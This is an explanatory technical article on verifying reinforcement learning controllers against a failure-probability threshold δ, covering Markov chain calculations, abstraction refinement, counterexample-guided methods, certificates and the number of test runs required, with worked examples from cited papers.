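# Safety thresholds and performance refinement in verified reinforcement learning agents

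## What it means to verify an agent against a failure threshold

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Engineers use it to train controllers for walking robots, drones and vehicles, and researchers study it for decisions about medical treatment. Training improves the agent's average performance, but an agent with a good average may still crash once every fifty runs. Where a crash matters, designers set a safety threshold, δ, which is the largest probability of failure they will accept. Verifying the agent means showing that its failure probability is no higher than δ, either by proof on a model or by sampling at a stated confidence. Engineers use the result to decide whether to deploy the controller as it is or improve it first.

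### Agents, policies and failure states

A reinforcement learning agent works in a loop. At each step it observes the state of its environment (for a robot, perhaps its position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores how well the task is going. The environment then moves to a new state. An episode is one complete run of this loop, ending when the agent reaches its goal, fails or runs out of time. The agent chooses its action in each state according to a rule called the policy, which is now usually a neural network. With a deterministic policy, the agent always takes the same action in a given state, while with a stochastic policy it chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on the state.

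The usual mathematical description of this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward.

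Verification also requires a set of failure states that the agent should never enter. For a vehicle, these might be all the states in which it touches something. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives examples from other fields, including a patient's death in intensive care and a blackout on a power grid. Rewards are no longer needed once training is over, because verification concerns only how often a fixed policy fails.

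Fixing the policy also simplifies the mathematics. With no decisions left to make, the Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain, which is a set of states with probabilities of moving between them. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives a small example. From position A, the action UP leads to position B with probability 0.2, and the policy takes UP with probability 0.3. The chain therefore moves from A to B with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Repeating this for every state the policy can reach, and adding the probabilities for actions that lead to the same state, gives a complete description of how the agent behaves in the model.

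### The verification problem

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) defines the problem using a set of start states, a set of failure states, a horizon of T steps and a threshold δ. A policy passes if, from every start state, the probability of reaching a failure state within T steps is at most δ.

Write F(s, k) for the probability of reaching a failure state within k steps from state s. It follows from three rules:

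- If s is a failure state, F(s, k) = 1.
- If s is not a failure state and k = 0, F(s, k) = 0, since no steps remain in which to fail.
- Otherwise, F(s, k) = Σ P(s, s′) · F(s′, k − 1), where the sum runs over every state s′ that the chain can reach in one step and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving there.

The calculation starts with zero steps left and works backwards one step at a time. For example, a warehouse robot might have three states: open floor, a tight corner, and collision. From open floor, it stays on open floor with probability 0.9 and enters the corner with probability 0.1. From the corner, it returns to open floor with probability 0.8 and collides with probability 0.2.

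| Steps left, k | F from open floor | F from the corner | F from collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.216 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0558 | 0.2304 | 1 |

The entry 0.038, for instance, is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2. Each row needs only the row above it.

With three states, a pocket calculator is enough to compute the failure probability exactly. A real robot has continuous positions and speeds, so it has infinitely many states, and a verifier has to group them and compute an upper bound on the failure probability instead.

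Bacci and Parker's definition limits the failure probability from every start state. Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning uses a weaker requirement, drawing the start state at random and limiting the average failure probability. Suppose a policy always fails from 1% of the start states and never fails from the rest. On average it fails 1% of the time, so it meets δ = 0.01. It does not meet Bacci and Parker's definition, because its failure probability from some start states is 1. Which version a designer wants depends on whether anybody could systematically end up in the bad 1%, for example because their loading bay is there.

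### A threshold needs its failure event, horizon, start states and model

"At most 2% failures" can't be checked until the designer also specifies the number of steps, the possible starting states, what counts as a failure, and the model of the environment. In the warehouse chain, changing any one of these can change whether the same policy meets the threshold δ = 0.02. A robot that starts on open floor meets the threshold over two steps but not over three. If it may also start in the corner, it exceeds the threshold in a single step, with a failure probability of 0.2. If entering the corner also counts as a failure, the two-step failure probability from open floor is 0.19 instead of 0.02. If the floor by the corner is more slippery than modeled, so that the chance of a collision from there is 0.3, the two-step probability rises to 0.03 and the policy no longer meets the threshold.

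Published results differ in these respects, and their horizons are often short. Bacci and Parker verified a bouncing-ball controller over 20 steps, an adaptive cruise control over 7 and an inverted pendulum over 6, which were typically the longest horizons they could manage within three hours of computation. Without a horizon, a small chance of failure at every step eventually adds up to near certainty. This presumably explains part of what Gross and Spieker found when they checked a policy for the climbing game Crazy Climber with no step limit. The collision probability was 0.0 when their model included only the policy's most probable action in each state, but 1.0 when it included every action the policy might take.

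A proof can also cover only some of the environment's start states. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) point out that related proofs for a standard benchmark, in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, began from only 15–30% of the start positions that the environment defines. Their own proofs cover all of them. They also tested policies for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, over a horizon of 200 steps. None of the policies with near-maximal reward passed, and for one of them the proof reached only 27 steps. Their verifier over-approximates the set of reachable states, so some policies that failed may be safe. Even so, the results are a reason not to infer safety from high reward.

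*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) makes the assumptions in its environment model unusually explicit. It combines a known, deterministic model of the physics with a separate fault model, in which an action fails to execute, or executes twice, with a given probability. All the randomness comes from the faults. A proof that assumes one fault in a hundred does not guarantee the safety of a robot whose worn motor causes faults more often.

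König and colleagues reject any positive δ. They argue that a probabilistic guarantee is insufficient for safety-critical deployment, and they require that no run from any start state ever fails. In their setting, this requirement is no stricter than any other threshold below 1, because the physics and the policy are both deterministic and the failure probability from a given start state is therefore either 0 or 1. If a motor sometimes ignores a command, however, a failure probability of exactly zero may be impossible for any policy that does useful work. The designer then has to decide what failure probability is tolerable or not use the machine.

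### Failure probability is not expected cost

Most work on safe reinforcement learning instead attaches a cost to undesirable states or actions and requires the expected total cost of an episode to stay below a budget. This is the right limit when a quantity accumulates and its total matters. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use before reaching a charger must not exceed what the battery holds. For collisions, however, a limit on expected total cost and a failure threshold can rank policies in opposite orders.

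For example, a robot might have to keep out of a marked zone, with a penalty of 1 for each step inside it. A robot following a "lingering" policy rarely enters the zone but gets stuck when it does, while one following a "clipping" policy often cuts across the zone's edge.

| Policy | Trips that enter the zone | Steps inside on such a trip | Failure probability | Expected cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
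| Lingering | 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Clipping | 1 in 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A cost budget of 0.3 admits the clipping policy and rules out the lingering one, while a failure threshold of 0.05 does the reverse. The failure threshold is the right criterion if a person is standing in the zone, but the cost budget might be the right one if the zone is only wet paint.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) state in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer can therefore guarantee a failure probability of at most δ = 0.05 by keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below 0.05. This limit is overly cautious because it also excludes the lingering policy, whose failure probability is only 0.01. The two limits are equivalent when a run can contain at most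 one failure, for example because a collision ends the episode. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) contains a proof based on that case.

A safety limit averaged over time steps is looser than a limit on whole episodes. Suppose a robot must be safe in 99% of its steps, and an episode has 100 steps. A policy that commits exactly one violation in every episode meets this requirement, even though its probability of failure per episode is 1. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) states formally that safety on average over the steps is necessary but not sufficient for safety over the whole episode.

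Discounting can cause a similar problem that is easier to miss. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a suitable cost limit implies a failure threshold of δ when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the guarantee weakens because a violation late in the episode adds little to the total cost. Their humanoid robot runs for ten seconds at 50 decisions a second, or 500 steps. With γ = 0.99, a common value, their formula shows that a nominal threshold of 0.01 would guarantee only that the probability of failure is at most about 0.30. They give a correction that restores the exact guarantee but makes the constraint stricter.

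Researchers use expected cost mostly because it is easy to train with. Cost adds up over steps just as reward does, so the same algorithms handle both, whereas Wachi and colleagues describe direct optimisation under a failure-probability limit as quite challenging. Mestres and colleagues developed theory that covers probability limits, but in their experiments such a limit tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is so sparse, and they trained with a cumulative cost instead. This is a reasonable way to produce a policy, but the policy's failure probability still has to be checked separately.

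### What kind of evidence, and over how many steps

A bound on the failure probability can come from proof or from sampling. Bacci and Parker prove their bound, which requires a mathematical model of the environment and access to the policy's network. The bound holds for the model without sampling error, but whether it holds for the real machine depends on how accurate the model is. When the dynamics are unknown, designers have to rely on data. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) addresses this case. It treats a guarantee of perfect safety as impractical and aims to verify that a whole trajectory stays safe with a chosen probability.

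Statistical evidence involves two probabilities that readers often confuse. In "with 95% confidence, at most 1% of runs fail", the 1% is δ, the bound on the robot's failure rate. The remaining 5% is the confidence parameter β, the chance that the test certifies a false bound. A proof on a model has no β, but it is vulnerable to model error, for which there is no agreed number. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists the mismatch between model and reality as an open problem. Calling an agent "verified" is therefore not very informative without stating the model or the confidence level.

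The same survey classifies verification methods by paradigm, guarantee strength, and temporal scope, which matters most for a failure threshold. Paradigm separates formal methods from probabilistic ones. Guarantee strength covers, among other things, whether a method is sound, so that it never passes a policy that violates the property, and complete, so that it always reaches a verdict when the property holds.

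Step-wise verification checks a single decision. In the survey's example, a robot's navigation policy reads distance sensors and chooses between forward, left and right. For a situation with an obstacle directly ahead, the verifier checks that the policy never chooses forward, either for the sensor reading in that situation or for any reading within a small error of it. This check doesn't cover what happens after the decision. Multi-step verification uses a set of start positions and a model of how the robot moves to check whether any trajectory from those positions ever reaches a collision.

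A policy can pass every step-wise check it is given and still crash, because small errors compound over a long run and carry the robot into situations that nobody checked. A limit on the failure probability within T steps is a multi-step property, so step-wise results alone cannot establish it. Most tools are still step-wise, because following the loop between policy and environment over time makes the set of states to consider grow very fast. Marzari and colleagues report that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, and only three of the methods they compare are multi-step.

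### A delivery robot, and two meanings of "refinement"

The simple example used from here on is a robot that delivers parcels across a building. Training has produced a fast policy, which takes the direct route through a busy hall, earns a reward of 10 per trip and has a failure probability of 0.02. A slow policy takes a longer route through a service corridor, earns 6 per trip and has a failure probability of 0.001. Failure means a collision, the horizon is one trip, and every trip starts at the same loading dock. For now, these figures are assumed to be exact.

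At δ = 0.02 the fast policy only just passes, and it would fail under the definition in Bacci and Parker's earlier paper, which requires a failure probability strictly below the threshold. At δ = 0.01 it fails, and the designer must refine it or fall back on the slow policy and lose 4 units of reward per trip. The horizon matters as much here as in the warehouse. Over a day of 50 independent trips, the fast policy has at least one collision with probability 0.64 and the slow policy with probability 0.05, so neither would pass if the designer meant the 1% threshold to apply to a whole day.

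If the figures are not exact, the verifier might show only that the fast policy's failure probability is at most 0.05 when δ = 0.02. The policy meets the threshold, but the analysis is too coarse to prove it. The designer then needs analysis refinement, which tightens the bounds by making the verifier's model finer, without changing the policy. Bacci and Parker did this for one version of their cruise-control check. A finer grouping of states lowered the upper bound on the failure probability from 0.62 to 0.084 and increased the computation time from 29 minutes to 85.

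Policy refinement changes the policy itself. The fast policy's true failure probability is 0.02, so no analysis, however fine, can show that it meets a threshold of δ = 0.01. The policy has to behave differently, perhaps by slowing down where the hall is crowded. Policy refinement can also improve performance. The slow policy's failure probability is 0.001, a tenth of what δ = 0.01 allows, so a designer might accept a somewhat higher failure probability in exchange for a quicker trip.

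## How the verdict decides between accepting, analysing further and changing the policy

Besides an upper bound U on the failure probability, some verifiers return a lower bound L, and the true value lies between the two. The designer's next step depends on where the threshold δ falls:

- If U ≤ δ, accept the policy. Even the worst value that the analysis allows is tolerable.
- If L > δ, change the policy. Even the best value that the analysis allows is too high, and a finer analysis can't alter that.
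- If L ≤ δ < U, the verdict is open. The policy may or may not meet the threshold, and the designer should tighten the bounds before touching it.

The warehouse robot, starting on open floor, has a true probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of colliding within two steps. Suppose the verifier groups many positions together and can only bound the chance of entering the corner between 0.05 and 0.15, and the chance of a collision from there between 0.1 and 0.3. The failure probability then lies between 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 and 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. A finer grouping might narrow the ranges to 0.09–0.11 and 0.18–0.22, which gives bounds of about 0.016 and 0.024.

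| Threshold δ | Coarse analysis (0.005 to 0.045) | Finer analysis (0.016 to 0.024) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | Change the policy | Change the policy |
| 0.01 | Open | Change the policy |
| 0.02 | Open | Open |
| 0.03 | Open | Accept |
| 0.05 | Accept | Accept |

The policy is the same in both columns. At δ = 0.02 the verdict remains inconclusive because the threshold equals the true failure probability, and only an exact analysis would lower U to that value. The coarse analysis gives a verdict for thresholds far from the true value.

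### Why an open verdict is not a reason to retrain

A safe policy can get an open verdict because the analysis is too weak to prove it safe. The delivery robot's fast policy, for instance, meets δ = 0.02 even when the verifier can prove only a bound of 0.05. If a designer treated this verdict as a failed test and retrained the policy with a heavier penalty for collisions, the result might be something like the slow policy, which earns 4 units less reward per trip.

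Retraining also means that the verifier's earlier proofs no longer apply. The bounds hold only for the network that was verified, and further training can change its behaviour anywhere, including in situations where the old network was provably safe. The new network needs its own verification and may turn out to be worse. A lower U after retraining doesn't necessarily mean a safer policy, since the new one may just be easier to analyse.

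The opposite mistake is to keep refining the analysis of a policy whose true failure probability is above δ. The upper bound U can never fall below that probability, so the verdict stays undecided until the designer obtains a lower bound L above δ, either from a proven counterexample or, at a stated confidence, from simulated runs. A method that returns no lower bound effectively has L = 0, so it can accept policies but never reject them.

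### Computing an upper bound for a neural policy

Bacci and Parker's 2022 method is of this kind. It handles stochastic policies in an environment with known, deterministic physics. In their cruise-control benchmark, a lead car drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and the policy controls a second car that starts 3 to 10 metres behind it at 26 to 32 metres per second. At each step the policy makes the second car speed up or slow down, and it fails if that car hits the lead car within seven steps.

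The method groups the infinitely many combinations of distance and speed into regions, which Bacci and Parker call abstract states. The policy may choose an action with different probabilities at different points in a region, so the model gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Such a model is called an interval Markov decision process.

Finding those ranges is the slow part. The policy network produces a score for each action, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The verifier looks for each action's highest and lowest scores anywhere in the region using mixed-integer linear programming, a type of optimisation in which the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record which of the network's units are switched on. The verifier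 then calculates an action's highest possible probability by combining its highest score with the lowest scores of the other actions.

For example, suppose that in some region the score for slowing down lies between 1 and 2, and the score for speeding up between 0 and 1. The probability of slowing down is then between e¹ / (e¹ + e¹) = 0.5 and e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88. The true range may be narrower, because the extreme scores may occur at different points in the region.

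The gap between the two probabilities, here 0.38, is the region's probability spread. The designer sets a limit φ, and the verifier keeps cutting the region in two until the spread in every piece is below φ. The example region would need cutting at φ = 0.33 but not at φ = 0.5. To save time, the verifier first samples 1,000 points in the region. If the probabilities at those points already differ too much, it cuts at once and skips the optimisation. It places the cut to separate points where the policy favours the action from points where it doesn't.

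The verifier computes where each action leads from each piece, and repeats the whole procedure for each step of the horizon. It then calculates backwards from the last step, as in the warehouse table, but always uses the worst piece of each region and the worst probabilities in each range. Bacci and Parker prove that the result is never below the policy's true failure probability.

No comparable proof exists for a lower bound. If a region contains even one failure state, the model counts the whole region as failed. The worst-case calculation can also combine pieces that no single run would visit together. Both simplifications leave an upper bound valid, but because of them, even a calculation that uses the most favourable probabilities in each range can exceed the true failure probability. Bacci and Parker acknowledge this and suggest using that figure only to guide the refinement.

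### The same policy, different verdicts

Bacci and Parker ran their tool with different values of φ and different region shapes. The regions could be rectangles, octagons, or polygons whose sides were fitted to the policy's decision boundary. They could also switch on a containment check, which merges a new region into an earlier one that contains it, making the model smaller but coarser. The last two columns below show the results of applying the decision rule to some of their bounds. The bouncing-ball rows use the larger of two sets of start states.

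| Benchmark | Regions | φ | Containment check | U | Minutes | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 | Open | Open |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0.0 | 33 | Accept | Accept |
| Bouncing ball | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 | Accept | Accept |
| Cruise control | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 | Open | Open |
| Cruise control | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 | Open | Open |
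| Cruise control | Octagons | 0.33 | Yes | 0.078 | 60 | Open | Accept |
| Cruise control | Fitted polygons | 0.33 | Yes | 0.47 | 70 | Open | Open |
| Cruise control | Rectangles | 0.33 | Yes | 0.084 | 85 | Open | Accept |
| Cruise control | Fitted polygons | 0.33 | No | 0.038 | 113 | Accept | Accept |
| Cruise control | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 | Accept | Accept |
| Inverted pendulum | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 | Open | Accept |

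This comparison only makes sense if all the rows for a benchmark concern the same trained network. Bacci and Parker imply this but don't state it. They conclude that the ball policy is fully safe and blame the rectangles for the high bound, which would be odd if the rectangles had been applied to a different policy. Bacci's doctoral thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), covers the same experiments and also refers to "the controller" for cruise control in the singular.

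The ball policy shows how a designer could retrain a policy unnecessarily. A designer with δ = 0.1 who had run only the rectangular analysis would have seen a bound of 0.63 and probably concluded that the policy was hopeless. A separate 33-minute run with octagons proves that, in the model, the policy never fails within the 20-step horizon.

For cruise control, all the bounds apply to the same failure probability, so the tightest one shows that the policy fails with probability at most 0.031. Of the twelve settings that Bacci and Parker tried, five give a bound low enough to accept the policy at δ = 0.1, and three do at δ = 0.05. The quickest successful run takes 60 minutes at δ = 0.1 and 113 minutes at δ = 0.05. At δ = 0.12, a 30-minute run would be enough. For δ below 0.031, none of the runs is conclusive. These times somewhat understate how long the method takes in practice, because a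 designer doesn't know in advance which setting will work and may have to go through several failed runs first.

A lower φ improves the bound, but the shape of the regions can matter more. At φ = 0.5 with the containment check, switching from rectangles to octagons cut the bound from 0.62 to 0.12 and took one extra minute. With the check on, the fitted polygons did much worse, although they were expected to do better than octagons. Bacci's explanation is that they produce a few very large regions, which absorb the smaller ones around them. If one of these large regions touches a failure state, every run that enters it counts as a failure in the model, and the high probability spreads back through the whole calculation.

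The splitting rule depends only on the probability spread, so a large region where the policy behaves uniformly passes the φ test and isn't split, even if one corner of it is a crash. φ controls how precisely the model describes the policy and has no direct connection with δ.

Bacci and Parker's earlier 2020 method connects refinement to the threshold δ. It gives each region of start states its own upper bound and splits only the regions whose bound is at least δ. It stops when no such regions remain or when the pieces become smaller than a set size. Bacci and Parker tested it on pendulum and cartpole controllers in which each action was executed twice with probability 0.2. Fifty refinement steps enlarged the pendulum model from about 160,000 to 225,000 states and proved additional start regions safe.

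This makes partial acceptance possible. If the analysis proves that the robot meets δ from most starting positions in the loading dock but is inconclusive for those near the door, the designer can accept the policy on condition that every trip starts away from the door. That may well take less effort than more analysis or more training, provided that someone can enforce the condition.

### A method that can also reject

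To reject a policy, the verifier has to prove that the policy's failure probability exceeds δ. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) does this for deterministic policies in environments where an action can have several random outcomes. The environments' states are made up of bounded integers, and there is no horizon, so the failure probability covers runs of any length. When the model doesn't specify which of several transitions an action triggers, the method assumes the worst case.

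The approach is a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique in software verification. The verifier describes states by a list of yes-or-no conditions, such as "x + y is at most 1", and treats all states with the same answers as a single state. It begins with one condition, whether the state is a failure, which gives a coarse model. If the worst-case failure probability in this model is at most δ, the policy is safe. Otherwise the model contains a counterexample, and the verifier checks whether the real system could produce it. If it could, the policy is unsafe. If not, the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier adds conditions that rule it out and repeats the check.

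With a requirement that the agent never fail, a counterexample is a single path to a failure state. With a probability threshold, it may take many paths. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the model contains three ways for a delivery robot to crash, with probabilities 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Together they add up to 0.06, which is over the threshold, but the total can be wrong in several ways:

- One of the paths may be physically impossible. The coarse model has joined two moves that no real state connects.
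- The path may be possible for the robot but not under this policy, because at some point along it the policy would have chosen a different action.
- Each path may be possible, but only from its own start state. If the path with probability 0.01 starts at another loading bay, no single trip has a crash probability of 0.06, and the paths that remain add up to only 0.05.
- The paths may share a start state as far as the environment is concerned, but under the policy's actual choices they may not.

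The verifier collects paths in order of probability until their total exceeds δ. It checks the environment first and the policy second, because reasoning about the network takes more computation. Its test for a shared start state under the policy can miss a genuine counterexample, but the verifier then refines the model further instead of giving a wrong answer. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends with a correct verdict, because there are only finitely many states to tell apart. It can still take a long time, and they limited each run to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

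They also built an incremental version, which doesn't need a δ from the designer. It starts with a threshold of 0, raises the threshold when it proves the policy unsafe and lowers it when it proves the policy safe. It reuses the conditions it learned at one threshold when it moves to the next. It stops when L and U are no more than 0.05 apart, and if it runs out of time, it returns the best interval it has found.

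Vinzent and colleagues tested this on 32 policies for planning puzzles. In one group, a policy stacks blocks that sometimes slip onto the table, and it fails if too many end up there. In another, a truck that carries more than one package may drop one. The search finished for 16 of the 32. Some intervals are tight, such as 0.37 to 0.41 after 18 seconds, while for all four truck policies the verifier ran out of time or memory with an interval of 0.1 to 1. Applying the decision rule to all 32 intervals gives these verdicts:

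| Threshold δ | Accept | Change the policy | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 22 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 | 12 |

At δ = 0.05 every policy has a definite verdict, including the 16 whose analysis never finished. An interval of 0.1 to 1 leaves the failure probability very uncertain, but it is enough to reject a policy when the threshold is 0.05. It also means that none of these policies would be acceptable at the thresholds designers would set for a real machine, so the experiments demonstrate rejection much better than acceptance.

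Design choices that seem unrelated to verification affect how much computation it takes. Some of the policies had a filter that removes inapplicable actions before the network chooses. The filter makes training easier but verification harder, and the analysis failed to finish for 9 of the 13 policies that had one. On 8 of the 32 policies, the verifier had to collect more than 10,000 crash paths. General-purpose probabilistic model checkers did far worse. Vinzent and colleagues encoded the networks for five of them, and only one solved any case.

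### Do thresholds near the true value cost most?

The warehouse example suggests that a threshold close to the true failure probability should take the longest to decide. Vinzent and colleagues timed their fixed-threshold version with several thresholds on three of the block-stacking policies. The times are in seconds, and a dash means the run exceeded its limits.

| Final interval for the policy | δ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
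|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 to 0.19 | 7,119 | 7,328 | 7,149 | 7,130 | 7,258 | 7,279 |
| 0.27 to 0.28 | 345 | 592 | 399 | 428 | 805 | 399 |
| 0.17 to 0.44 | 901 | 903 | 906 | – | – | – |

The policy in the second row fits the expectation, since deciding δ = 0.3, just above its failure probability, took twice as long as deciding δ = 0.5. The third policy roughly fits too. Rejecting it at low thresholds took 15 minutes, while δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.3 remained undecided. The fixed-threshold version couldn't decide δ = 0.5 either, but the incremental version did so in 34 minutes, presumably because of the conditions it had already collected.

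For the first policy, the threshold made practically no difference to how long a verdict took. Every verdict took about two hours, even at δ = 0.2, just above the policy's failure probability. The incremental run on this policy spent almost none of its time on counterexamples, so the likely reason is that building the model took nearly all the time and was necessary at any threshold.

Evidence from only three policies suggests that a designer could compute an interval first, since the incremental version took about as long as the fixed-threshold one in many cases. The interval shows whether δ lies far from the plausible values or among them, and the designer can reuse it if the threshold later changes.

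### Certificates, and the price of very small thresholds

When the threshold δ is very small, its size can determine how hard the proof is. Certificates are the clearest example. A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to every state and satisfies conditions that together imply the policy meets the threshold. The verifier only has to check these conditions, without following runs through the system.

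Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, study policies that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state first. They require success with probability at least ρ, so δ = 1 − ρ, and never reaching the goal also counts as failure. There is no horizon. Their starting point is an existing type of certificate, the reach-avoid supermartingale, which has three conditions:

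- V is at most 1 in every start state.
- V is at least 1/δ in every unsafe state.
- Wherever V is below 1/δ and the agent has not reached the goal, V falls on average with each step.

The same reasoning applies to a gambler in a losing game. A gambler who starts with 1 coin and loses on average in every round has at most a 1% chance of ever holding 100 coins. With δ = 0.01, V would have to climb from 1 to 100 for the agent to fail, so the agent fails with probability at most 0.01.

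V has to rise from 1 to 1/δ between the start states and the unsafe states, so its maximum slope is at least (1/δ − 1) divided by the distance between them. The verifier can check the third condition only at the points of a grid and has to allow for how much V might change between them, so a steeper V requires a finer grid. Making δ ten times smaller makes V about ten times steeper and, with a uniform grid, requires points about ten times closer together in every direction. That means 100 times as many points for a system with two state variables and 10,000 times as many for one with four.

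Badings and colleagues reduce this cost by working with the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to ln(1/δ). For a distance of 1, the minimum slopes compare as follows:

| Threshold δ | Minimum slope of V | Minimum slope of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 9.2 |
| 0.000001 | 999,999 | 13.8 |

Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 makes V about 10,000 times steeper in the original form, but only three times steeper in the logarithmic form. The logarithmic form makes the averaging condition somewhat harder to satisfy, but Badings and colleagues report that the gain outweighs this in practice. In their worked example with δ = 0.0001, the new condition allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each direction. The new condition and a better way of estimating how steep a neural network is let them verify policies at thresholds as low as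 δ = 0.000001.

That is tens of thousands of times stricter than the 0.031 that Bacci and Parker reached for cruise control, although the benchmarks differ and Badings and colleagues also allow the policy to change during the process. The gap is still good evidence that the difficulty of meeting a strict threshold depends heavily on how the proof is set up. A designer who finds that one tool can't prove a threshold below 0.03 hasn't learned much about whether 0.001 is provable.

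Barrier certificates are a related method that uses a finite horizon. In the version that *LUCID* (2025) describes, a non-negative function B is at most η in the start states and at least 1 in the unsafe states, and rises on average by no more than c per step. The probability of failure within T steps is then at most η + cT. If η = 0.005, a threshold of 0.01 over 100 steps requires c to be at most 0.00005. Ten times as many steps would require a c ten times smaller, so a longer horizon makes the proof harder, much as a lower threshold does. According to *LUCID*, this bound can be overly conservative in practice.

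Some requirements are false, so no method can verify them. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, as in the usual bell-curve model of noise, the system eventually leaves its safe set with probability 1. Without a finite time horizon, no limit δ below 1 on the failure probability can then be met. The paper therefore defines safety over a finite horizon and allows a non-zero failure probability. Badings and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming bounded noise.

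### When the proof attempt fails

A failed certificate also leaves the verdict undecided, because a better certificate might exist for the same policy. *VeRecycle* (2025) notes that certificates are hard to construct by mathematical analysis when the policy is a neural network, so researchers now train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Marzari and colleagues object that this only moves the burden of verification, since someone must then verify the second network.

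Badings and colleagues' procedure starts with a policy from ordinary reinforcement learning and trains a certificate V for it. When the verifier finds a grid point that violates a condition, it checks whether a finer grid could help. Suppose V must be at most 1 in a start state. If V is 0.98 there but the verifier can only guarantee that V is at most 1.05 across the surrounding cell, smaller cells may be enough to prove the condition, so the verifier splits only the cells in question. If V is 1.2 in the start state, no grid will help, so the verifier stops refining and returns the violations to the learner as counterexamples.

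This resembles the decision rule from the beginning of the section, except that a value of 1.2 proves only that the certificate is wrong, not that the policy's failure probability exceeds δ. The learner nevertheless adjusts both networks, so it may change a policy that already satisfied the requirement. Badings and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their task as, in effect, computing some policy that satisfies the requirement. Their training objective rewards the policy for helping to satisfy the certificate's conditions and contains no term for the original reward. The goal requirement preserves part of the task, but a designer who cares about speed or energy use has to measure those again afterwards.

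*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with continuous-time systems, first considers how to learn a certificate for a given controller and threshold without changing the controller, and then how to train the controller and certificate together. This order is better for a policy that already performs well, because the policy may pass as it is.

Analysis can't continue indefinitely. Marzari and colleagues note that splitting regions until the result is conclusive can take an exponential number of checks in the worst case. For example, the pendulum policy's upper bound over six steps is 0.057, slightly above δ = 0.05, so the verdict at that threshold is inconclusive. Bacci reports that the analysis with octagons exceeded the three-hour limit, as did an attempt to extend the horizon to seven steps. Bacci and Parker also report timeouts for smaller values of φ.

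A designer in this position can use more computing time, try another method, or restrict the start states. Changing the policy is also reasonable. A pendulum policy that stays further from the edge might get a bound of 0.04 from the same 71-minute analysis, which may be worth a small loss of reward if the alternative is a week of computation. The designer should still keep the old policy, since nobody has shown that anything is wrong with it and a better verifier may later bring its bound below 0.05. Until one does, the policy hasn't met the threshold, and deploying it because 0.057 is nearly 0.05 would amount to setting a new threshold.

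## How many test runs a threshold demands

A designer without a model of the environment they trust can run the policy many times, in a simulator or on the real machine, and count the failures. Stricter thresholds require more runs.

### The failure-free rule

Let p be the policy's true failure probability. A single run avoids failure with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is above δ, that probability is below (1 − δ)^N. A designer who accepts a policy only after N runs without a failure therefore accepts one that exceeds the threshold with probability at most

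β = (1 − δ)^N.

Solving for N gives N = ln β / ln(1 − δ), rounded up. For δ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this is 2.996 / 0.01005 = 298.1, so the test takes 299 runs.

| Threshold δ | Runs at 95% confidence | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 0.000001 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 6,907,752 |

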